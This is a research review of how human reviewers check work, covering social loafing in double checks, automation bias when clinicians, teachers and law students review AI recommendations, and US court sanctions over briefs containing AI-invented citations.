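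Second checkers also made far fewer false alarms than either of the other groups. In an advice firm, the equivalent would be fewer false objections from a reviewer who sees the author's reasoning. Cymek suggests that second checkers had become more cautious about marking anything new. The same caution could make a reviewer reluctant to raise justified objections.

In the second experiment, Cymek calculated each pair's score by combining the targets found by a first checker with those found by a second checker who had never seen the first checker's marks. Marks from a real partner might have drawn the second checker's attention to targets already found and away from the others. The result therefore doesn't show that pairs who see each other's work do as well as pairs who don't.

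Two studies of ultrasonic testing also found no loafing. Bertović had people search images of a copper component for cracks and other flaws. In one study, first checkers who expected a second check found as many flaws as people working alone. In the other, second checkers who believed their partner was highly experienced found as many as those who knew nothing about the partner. The first checker had found only 66% of the flaws, so both groups could see that many remained.

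These null results don't rule out moderate loafing, because Cymek chose a sample size (about 20 people per group) that would reveal large differences.

### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other watched Panda appear to photograph some boards, then received images on which it had supposedly marked the defects. The robot didn't inspect anything, and the researchers had set the marks in advance.

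The 320 images contained 96 defects. Panda marked every defect in the first three blocks but missed 5 of the 24 in the last. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students checking after Panda found 3.3. Both groups' time per image fell from about 19 seconds to about 11. They uncovered similar areas, mostly around 90% of each board, and reported similar effort and responsibility.

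The researchers suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They inferred this from the missed defects, because the experiment did not measure attention. The evidence on missed defects is also borderline, since the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

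The groups also had different experiences before the last block. Students working alone had been finding defects throughout, whereas those checking after Panda had seen 240 images without an unmarked defect and had good reason to expect none. People tend to miss more of what they rarely see, even when working alone. The researchers could have tested for this by adding a group that worked alone on boards with no defects until the last block.

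The second check was weaker, but the robot and student together still did much better than one person. If the students kept all of Panda's correct marks, the pair found about 94 of the 96 defects, while a student alone found about 77. A manager who saw only this total would have no reason to suspect that the human checkers had become less effective.

In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person and with a robot. Participants tended to report less effort when working with the robot, but they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. In the later experiment, by contrast, participants performed worse but did not report less effort.

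### Lower effort or justified trust

A second checker may do less because someone else shares the job, which is ordinary social loafing. They may also do less because the first checker is usually right, and that may be a reasonable judgement about where to spend time. Kathleen Richardson, a professor of ethics who was not involved in the robot experiment, explained its results the second way. In comments reported by SHRM, the human resources association, she rejected the idea that the students were collaborating with the robot and said that workers let a tool do what they think it can do.

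The collective effort model does not separate the two reasons, because a reliable partner also makes one's own effort less useful. This is also why Conte and Jacobs could not separate them by varying the first checker's reliability. The 2022 experiment and the robot experiment can't separate them either, because in both, only the people who shared the job saw a long run of correct answers.

The 2018 experiments come closest. All the pairs shared the monitoring, but those who expected individual feedback checked as much as people working alone. The partners could therefore do the work, but did less of it when they thought nobody would see their individual results. This doesn't prove that they were wrong to trust each other, since people may do a check they think is pointless if someone is counting their checks.

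In the 2016 experiment, partners never saw each other's results, so they had no track record to trust. They still checked less, which suggests that sharing the task itself had an effect. The first checker in a sequence also has no earlier verdict to rely on, but in the experiments by Cymek, Manzey and Bertović, first checkers showed no significant loss of effort or accuracy. Knowing that someone else will check is apparently not always enough to make people less careful.

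A better experiment would show everyone the same marks, correct at first and later incomplete. Half the participants would believe the marks came from a colleague who shared the job, and the other half that they came from a finished earlier stage and the result now depended on them alone. If only the first group overlooked the unmarked errors, sharing would be the cause. If both groups did, the more likely causes would be trust in the marks or the long stretch with nothing to find.

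Even justified trust can defeat the purpose of a review, because a reviewer who stops reading the files also stops learning whether the adviser still deserves that trust. In a related process that psychologists call learned carelessness, people gradually check a highly reliable system less because nothing goes wrong when they skip a check.

### Individual feedback as a remedy

If reviewers make less effort because nobody will notice, the 2018 result suggests it would help to tell them in advance that they will receive their own results. A signature on a form is weaker because it shows who reviewed the file, but nobody judges how well they read it.

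Planted errors could supply those results. Airports project images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. This also makes targets less rare, which helps screeners find real weapons. An advice firm could do the same with altered files, and tell each reviewer which errors they caught and which of their objections were wrong.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with faulty automation and made some of them more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. More careful pilots may feel more accountable, so this doesn't show that making pilots feel more accountable would make them more careful.

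In the 2018 experiments, people expected feedback only once, after a single session, so the results don't show whether the effect would last through months of routine reviews.

### Beyond students and short sessions

Most participants in the Berlin experiments were students or came from a university's pool of volunteers, and they worked for 48 to 90 minutes. Their partners were usually strangers and sometimes simulated by a script, and wrong answers harmed nobody. Professionals could be more careful because they have training and a reputation to protect, but they could also become less careful after years of doing the same work with colleagues they know and trust.

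Laboratory experiments may also understate loafing, because participants know that someone is studying them. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch said that motivation tends to fall much more during long, routine shifts with little feedback. Her colleague Cymek called for tests in real workplaces with skilled workers who regularly work alongside robots.

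The tasks also differ from advice because they have a definite answer that a careful search will find, such as whether a letter is an E. These experiments are therefore more relevant to spotting a missing surrender charge than to judging a client's attitude to risk.

Recent studies of teams that include AI mostly don't measure second checks. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which reports field experiments on teamwork, suggests that people may delegate more readily to an AI agent because there is no social penalty for doing so. It also cites earlier findings that people reduce their effort when an AI's predictions are confident. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs held discussions with an AI agent using three screen layouts. The partner with stronger preferences reported less loafing in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two, though the overall difference was borderline.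 The more flexible partner reported no difference. Both results are self-reported, and in the robot experiment, self-reports did not reflect the missed defects.

There is less evidence from workplaces. In interview studies that Cymek cites, health workers said that double-checking can weaken individual responsibility, and that people neglect it under time pressure and defer to senior colleagues. The 2026 trial of independent double checks comes closer to a replication, because its less experienced nurses did worse as first checkers than when they checked alone. First checkers in the Berlin laboratory did not do worse, so a blind check may maintain effort less well among junior ward staff than it did among volunteers looking for letters.

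## Experiments in which people review AI recommendations

In one experiment, students who checked circuit boards that a robot had already inspected found fewer of the defects it had missed than students working alone. In most newer experiments, an AI system suggests a diagnosis, a job applicant or a legal finding, and a person decides whether to accept the suggestion. Some participants follow wrong recommendations, an error called automation bias, while others reject sound ones.

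### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers usually show people a mix of correct and incorrect AI recommendations and count their mistakes. Following a wrong recommendation is called over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is called under-reliance. For a second reviewer, over-reliance means missing an error and under-reliance means raising a false objection.

These counts don't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, because a person may agree with a wrong answer they would have given anyway. Some researchers therefore have participants answer before and after seeing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with the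 sources it cited, and could change their own.

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) in which they were wrong and CORA was right, a rate researchers call relative AI reliance. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) in which they were right and CORA was wrong, a rate called relative self-reliance. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both.

The 64.6% overstates the catch rate because it leaves out the cases in which both CORA and the physician were wrong. The published counts imply 44 of these, and the physician did not end up with the right answer in any of them. Including these cases, physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%.

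| | CORA right | CORA wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 | 48 | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 | 31 | 608 (82.6%) |

The physicians' accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points with CORA's help. But CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians were not a useful check on them. They corrected 31 errors but replaced or rejected 67 right answers. The questions were exam-style, with a single right answer, and a physician who can examine the patient might have more to add.

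### Agreeing with 95% of the recommendations

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 recommendations and 40 are wrong. A reviewer agrees with 950 and objects to 50, but only 10 of those 50 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer has caught 25% of the errors and let the other 30 through.

The reviewer's overall accuracy is no better a guide to the catch rate than their agreement rate. They were correct on 930 recommendations, or 93%, approving 920 sound ones and rejecting 10 wrong ones. Someone who approved everything unread would have been correct on 960.

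*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result among law students. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond. The students separately checked whether 188 debt cases met each legal requirement. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence supported the balance the original lender had written off, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. If they found defects equally often, those two figures imply that each student faulted about 9% of the cases, and that when one student faulted a case, another did so only a little over half the time.

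Experimenters get round this by including many more errors than a reviewer would normally encounter. That gives them enough errors to count, but it may also make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Physicians given partly wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unmodified for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

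| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, they used a scoring guide designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

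The group averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, and all the cases were equally hard, its first-choice diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught wrong advice, because some never read it. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians who did read the wrong advice probably did worse than 62%.

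The trial also had no group working without AI. It shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight, which EU law requires for some AI systems, prevents discrimination.

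The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, then received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" model, which used gender and nationality among other facts, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model did not use gender or nationality.

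Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of applicants. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

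The professionals hardly followed either AI. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more with AI than without it, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. So the generic AI influenced their choices, although they often overrode it and had been told about its bias.

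Gaudeul and colleagues call the low adherence algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. They conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. But in their analysis, these preferences influenced choices as much with AI as without it, so the professionals may have been deciding as they always did. The results do support the conclusion in EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary of the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

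The experiment can't provide a catch rate because the researchers did not plant any errors. A discriminatory recommendation was also not necessarily a wrong prediction. In the banking task, the generic model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair model. A professional who rejected the generic AI's advice might have acted fairly and still lost money.

In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also wanted to know whether their decisions were right, which they never learned during the experiment.

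Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two experiments in which auditors also discounted high-quality advice from specialists who had used AI. The researchers think the auditors felt their own AI skills were inadequate and dismissed the advice defensively. If that is right, a reviewer might object to a sound AI draft for reasons unrelated to the client.

Specialists may also have good reason to trust themselves. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, but relied little on either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this with its own small study, in which the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. Asking reviewers how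 much they trust an AI system is therefore a poor substitute for counting how many of its recommendations they accept.

### Do people and AI do better together?

In several medical trials, AI has helped physicians, but physicians using AI have not done better than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although it performed strongly by itself. In a later trial on treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

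Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two workflows with 70 clinicians, one in which the AI gave the first opinion and one in which it gave the second. *AI Consilium* reports that both workflows improved on conventional resources, but neither was shown to be better than the AI alone.

A reviewer improves on the AI only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce. The physicians in the CORA study introduced more errors than they corrected. To improve on the AI, a reviewer needs knowledge it lacks or a quick way to find out when it is wrong.

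Worledge and colleagues designed a system, the Default Assistant, that checks a creditor's court papers against seven legal requirements and highlights the passage or table that supports each finding. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate than unaided students on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Where a requirement meant searching through many documents, errors fell by up to 62%. These figures compare students with and without the assistant, so they don't show whether the students improved on the assistant's own findings.

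This trial comes closest to a compliance review of financial advice, because both involve checking a long file against a list of rules. But the trial's seven requirements, such as including a signed declaration, were fairly definite, while it is often much less clear whether a recommendation is suitable.

### Experience

The clearest figures on experience come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested ratings for them, but the researchers had set the suggestions in advance. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

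| Radiologists' experience | Right rating when suggestion was right | Right rating when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap between the columns reflects how much the correct suggestions helped, since neither column shows how the radiologists did without suggestions.

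*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a result in the same direction from a smaller study, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training, but with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller.

A firm that has junior staff check AI drafts may therefore be choosing the people least likely to find the errors. Training them in AI might help, but wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it didn't measure how much the training helped.

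### Explanations and citations

An explanation might help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians, some of whom received predictions from a deliberately biased AI. *From model failure to system harm* reports that the biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% when the AI highlighted the parts of the image it had relied on, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The difference was not statistically significant.

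Written explanations can increase agreement with a recommendation whether or not the explanations are right. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

Citations were strongly associated with the physicians' decisions in the CORA study, for better and worse. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer.

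| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, but almost never when no source did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Physicians already inclined to believe CORA may also have read its sources more generously.

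How much citations help may depend on what the system cites. CORA draws on textbooks, guidelines and published cases, and an accurate quotation from a textbook may still not apply to the patient. The Default Assistant cites the court papers under review, so a student who follows the citation sees the evidence that decides the matter. In financial advice, the equivalent would be a link to the page of the client's old contract that states the surrender charge, rather than to a general article about surrender charges.

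Citations also don't show what an AI draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missed court ruling. A reviewer can check a quotation against the original, but has to redo the research to find a missing ruling because nothing in the draft points to it. A fixed list of requirements makes some omissions easier to notice because the reviewer knows what should be there.

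### Stated confidence

If an AI system reliably estimated its own confidence, a reviewer could spend most of their time on the doubtful answers. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three chatbots to decide 60 cases in Indian contract law and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 cases (31.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and ChatGPT in 4 (6.7%). A reviewer who skimmed the confident answers would probably miss these errors.

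Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, so its ratings could hardly have helped anyone tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the ratings. No one reviewed the answers in this part of the study, so it shows how misleading such ratings can be, but not how reviewers respond to them.

Confidence ratings from other sources may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval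 1.4 to 13.9).

The case ratings were an average from three AI models of different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion from other machines. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from those ratings and how much from the general accuracy figure. Using planted errors may also make this method look more effective than it is. Other models can easily notice a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

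### Judging first

Reviewers who decide on an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

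One randomly chosen group answered first, then saw an AI recommendation and gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation before answering and could reconsider later. Half the recommendations were misleading. In one scenario, a quiet pupil was taking notes and finishing the work, but the misleading recommendation described the silence as a lack of engagement.

| | Judged first | Saw AI first |
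|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first, before seeing the AI's recommendation, nearly halved the share of misleading recommendations that people copied completely. It did not make them significantly worse at using sound advice, although the 95% interval includes odds of a correct answer up to 40% lower. People who saw misleading advice first did worse than a group working without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. Judging first therefore seems to have protected people from the bad advice but not helped them learn anything from it.

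The participants were students answering multiple-choice questions, and Yan had not publicly registered the analysis in advance. The protection was also far from complete, as participants still fully accepted one in four misleading recommendations. In the CORA study, the physicians always answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance requires reviewers to give an initial answer before they see the AI's advice, and giving one may itself make them more resistant to wrong advice. Reviewers who open the AI's draft first, as most probably would in an office, may do worse than reviewers measured this way.

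### Time pressure, rare errors and fluent text

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. The editorial published with Jabbour and colleagues' study argued that time pressure was likely to worsen automation bias, but the study did not test this. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Time pressure presumably has a similar effect, since it makes any check harder to finish.

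Attorneys at the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied spend about four minutes on each default judgment request, in which they have to verify more than a dozen requirements. Students who later checked the same kind of case took 14.1 minutes on average. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. These errors can't be attributed to haste alone, because the students had clearer written guidelines as well as more time.

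None of these trials varied how often the AI was wrong. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and misleading and sound advice were equally frequent in Yan's. The share was 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and 12.5% in the CORA study. The robot experiment suggests that people are less attentive after a long run without errors, so a reviewer who sees one wrong draft a week may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

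When errors are rare, false objections also do more harm overall. The physicians in the CORA study corrected 34% of the AI's wrong answers and spoiled 10.4% of its right ones. At those rates, corrections outnumber new errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. If it were wrong 5% of the time, the physicians would correct 17 of every 1,000 answers and spoil 99. False objections do less harm in financial advice, because an adviser can rewrite a sound recommendation and still end up with a suitable one. Even so, as the AI improves, reviewers must make fewer false objections for their review to reduce errors overall.

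Fluent writing is a plausible cause of automation bias, because an AI system writes its wrong answers as smoothly as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly. Yan's misleading recommendations were professional in tone and the experts rated them as plausible, but the same was true of the sound advice, and the study had no badly written version for comparison. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same wrong recommendation in polished and in clumsy prose.

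### Financial, tax and legal advice

A brief search found no trial in which professionals reviewed AI-written financial, tax or legal advice containing planted errors. The closest trial in law is the Default Assistant trial, but its participants were students, the errors were the AI's own rather than planted, and the AI was checking court papers rather than advising a client.

In the closest studies on pensions and tax, the participants were the people receiving the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two AI recommendations on how to invest a pension. People changed their portfolios substantially in response. The changes mostly affected how much risk they took, and did not reliably improve their returns for that level of risk. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* compared how much taxpayers who prepare their own tax returns rely on an AI adviser and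 on a certified accountant.

If clients readily act on AI advice, it matters more that a professional checks the advice before it is issued. But neither study shows whether a professional would catch the errors. The medical results are the best available guide, though they may overstate how often professionals would catch errors in advice to clients. The physicians received the relevant facts in the written case, but a client's file may be incomplete.

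### Adding a second human reviewer

In the trials above, each participant decided alone, so none of the trials tested whether a second person would catch the AI errors that the first had accepted. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists with AI support read the highest-risk mammograms, but the researchers did not compare their readings with those of a single radiologist using AI on the same images.

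A second reviewer might add less than expected, because the same persuasive draft would mislead both people. If each caught 34% of the AI's errors, as the physicians in the CORA study did, and their misses were independent, together they would catch 56%. With high dependence, as defined in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, they would catch 45%. A second reviewer who also sees that a colleague has approved the draft could do even worse.

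Chanda and colleagues may already have the data for a first estimate of how often two physicians miss the same error. Three physicians separately answered each of 192 questions, and all three saw the same answer and sources from CORA. The data could be used to count how often a second physician accepted a wrong answer that the first had accepted. Testing what happens when the second physician knows what the first decided would need a new trial.

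## Court filings with AI-invented citations that passed several lawyers

The AI experiments tested people working alone, but court records in the United States show what happened when several lawyers handled the same AI-generated text. One of the lawyers had asked an AI system for court decisions to support an argument, and it had invented citations, which referred to decisions that don't exist or included quotations that no judge wrote.

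These cases are useful because the error is clear. A reviewer can usually check in a legal database within minutes whether a cited decision exists. A difference of opinion or missing information in the file cannot explain why a reviewer missed an invented one.

Judges also often make the lawyers explain under oath who wrote, read and filed the document, what each person checked, and what each assumed a colleague had done. Lawyers facing punishment have a reason to say their assumptions were honest, so these accounts are better evidence of what they failed to check than of what they believed.

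### Lacey v. State Farm: an outline from another firm

Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. In April 2025 he asked both sides for briefs on whether he should inspect documents that State Farm wanted to withhold.

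About nine of the 27 citations in Lacey's brief were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist, according to Wilner's order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Trent Copeland, the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial and had used three AI tools to collect notes and cases. On 9 April he emailed an outline to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, a junior lawyer there who had once worked at Copeland's firm, used the outline to write the brief. Copeland approved the draft on 13 April, and his firm filed it the next day.

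| Who | Part in the brief | What they checked | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, partner, Ellis George | Wrote the outline, approved the draft | No citations | His notes were accurate, and somebody had checked the citations before filing |
| Vahedy, associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft | The cases he had found himself | Copeland's firm had already checked the cases in the outline |
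| Ryan Keech, partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft | The request and the factual examples | Copeland's citations were right, and the final steps would include a full citation check |
| An associate, Ellis George | Helped to revise the draft | No statement in the order | No statement in the order |
| Copeland's assistant | Helped to upload the brief | Noticed that the team was using several drafts | No statement in the order |

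Vahedy thought the check had happened before the outline reached him, Keech expected it to happen before filing, and Copeland assumed it was complete. Copeland said the drafting team had added most of the cases themselves. So somebody may have checked most of the citations, but not the ones from the outline, which contained the invented material.

Even a small check would probably have found an error. A reviewer who looked up five of the 27 citations at random would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of the nine wrong ones. But the chance of including at least one of the two non-existent decisions would have been only 34%, and some of the other errors were minor, such as a wrong page number.

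K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using specialist AI research tools until they had completed training, and neither Vahedy nor Keech had access. But they could still receive AI-generated text by email from another firm. Copeland had received training on one of the tools and had read the California State Bar's guidance on the risks of AI.

Wilner found the first errors when he looked up several of the decisions. Shortly after 4 pm on the day of filing, he told the lawyers that he could not verify two citations. About two hours later they sent a new version with those two corrected or replaced, but about half a dozen other AI errors remained. Copeland had supplied the replacements and Vahedy had confirmed them. Keech later said he had thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations and due to trouble with formatting and filing. Two false citations from one outline were a good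 reason to check everything else in it.

Wilner then ordered a complete check. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each swore that they had gone through every citation, and all three gave page 477 for a passage that Wilner had found on page 483. Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues', so the three matching answers were not independent.

In May Wilner rejected the briefs and refused Lacey's request for the documents, although she had done nothing wrong. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He found that the lawyers' collective conduct was equivalent to bad faith, but he called the affair a "collective debacle" and sanctioned none of them individually.

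### Johnson v. Dunn: citations added by a supervisor

Frankie Johnson, a prisoner in Alabama, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions. The first asked for permission to question Johnson under oath, and the second asked the court to make him provide answers and documents. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama identifies four false citations in the first motion and one in the second.

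William Cranford wrote both motions and sent them to his supervisors for review. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them without looking them up. Cranford then corrected any typing errors and filed the motions. Reeves introduced the invented citations while reviewing the motions, and nobody reviewed his additions.

| Who | Part in the motions | What they checked | What they believed | Sanction |
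|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves, partner | Reviewed both drafts and added the citations | None of the citations he added | Knew that the firm's policy limited AI use | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
| Cranford, lawyer in Reeves's group | Wrote, signed and filed both | Grammar and typing errors in the additions | He did not normally need to check a supervisor's citations | Same as Reeves |
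| William Lunsford, partner and head of the group | Did not read the first, skimmed the second | Facts and headings in the second | Reeves had reviewed it, and whoever adds a citation checks it | Same as Reeves |
| Daniel Chism, associate | Received drafts by email; his name was on the first | Nothing | No belief recorded | None |
| Lynette Potter, lawyer at the firm | Cranford put her name on the second by mistake | Nothing | Did not know about the motions | None |

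Lunsford approved the second motion within about fifteen minutes. He told the court that he would have reviewed it in more detail if he had been the only reviewer. His explanation matches the reduced effort that the laboratory experiments measured, and it also fits diffusion of responsibility. Cranford had less excuse for overlooking the additions to the first motion. Reeves had made them as tracked changes, so Cranford saw exactly which citations were new but did not check them.

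Johnson's lawyers reported the false citations on 15 May. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the cases herself and demanded an explanation the next day. Butler Snow admitted that its lawyers had not verified the AI's citations.

Courts usually punish such a mistake under Rule 11 of the federal court rules. Under this rule, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, as far as the lawyer can tell after reasonable inquiry. But Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, so Manasco had to use the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which required her to find bad faith or something equivalent. She found it in all three lawyers' conduct. Besides imposing the sanctions in the table, she made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She thought fines would be too weak because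 earlier fines had not stopped other lawyers from doing the same thing.

Manasco released Butler Snow without sanction because the firm had taken reasonable precautions. Since June 2023, its policy had required written permission to use AI for research and a full check of the results by traditional methods. Afterwards, the firm promised more training and a new procedure requiring someone to confirm that every citation in a filing exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior colleague sends it to them.

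### Two cases from 2026

In February 2026 Julie Robinson, a federal judge in Kansas, punished lawyers for a brief they had filed the previous July for Lexos Media IP, which was suing the retailer Overstock over patents. One of the lawyers, Sandeep Seth, gave a sworn account in Lexos Media IP's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). He said he wrote most of the brief himself but twice asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. The second time, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, because he thought this would produce the most relevant cases.

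Seth sent both drafts to the other lawyers without telling them he had used ChatGPT. He had intended to check the citations before filing, but two close relatives were dying in hospital, and he may have thought he already had. The other lawyers did not catch the errors, and Overstock pointed them out in its reply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI Hallucinated Cites in Brief*.

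Thyagarajan reported that Robinson held all five lawyers who signed had broken Rule 11. Minnesota Lawyer's *Kansas federal judge penalizes 5 lawyers for AI-generated fake legal citations* (2026) reports fines of $1,000 to $5,000. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* lists fines of $3,000 each for two of Seth's colleagues and $1,000 for a third, which leaves the $5,000 fine for Seth.

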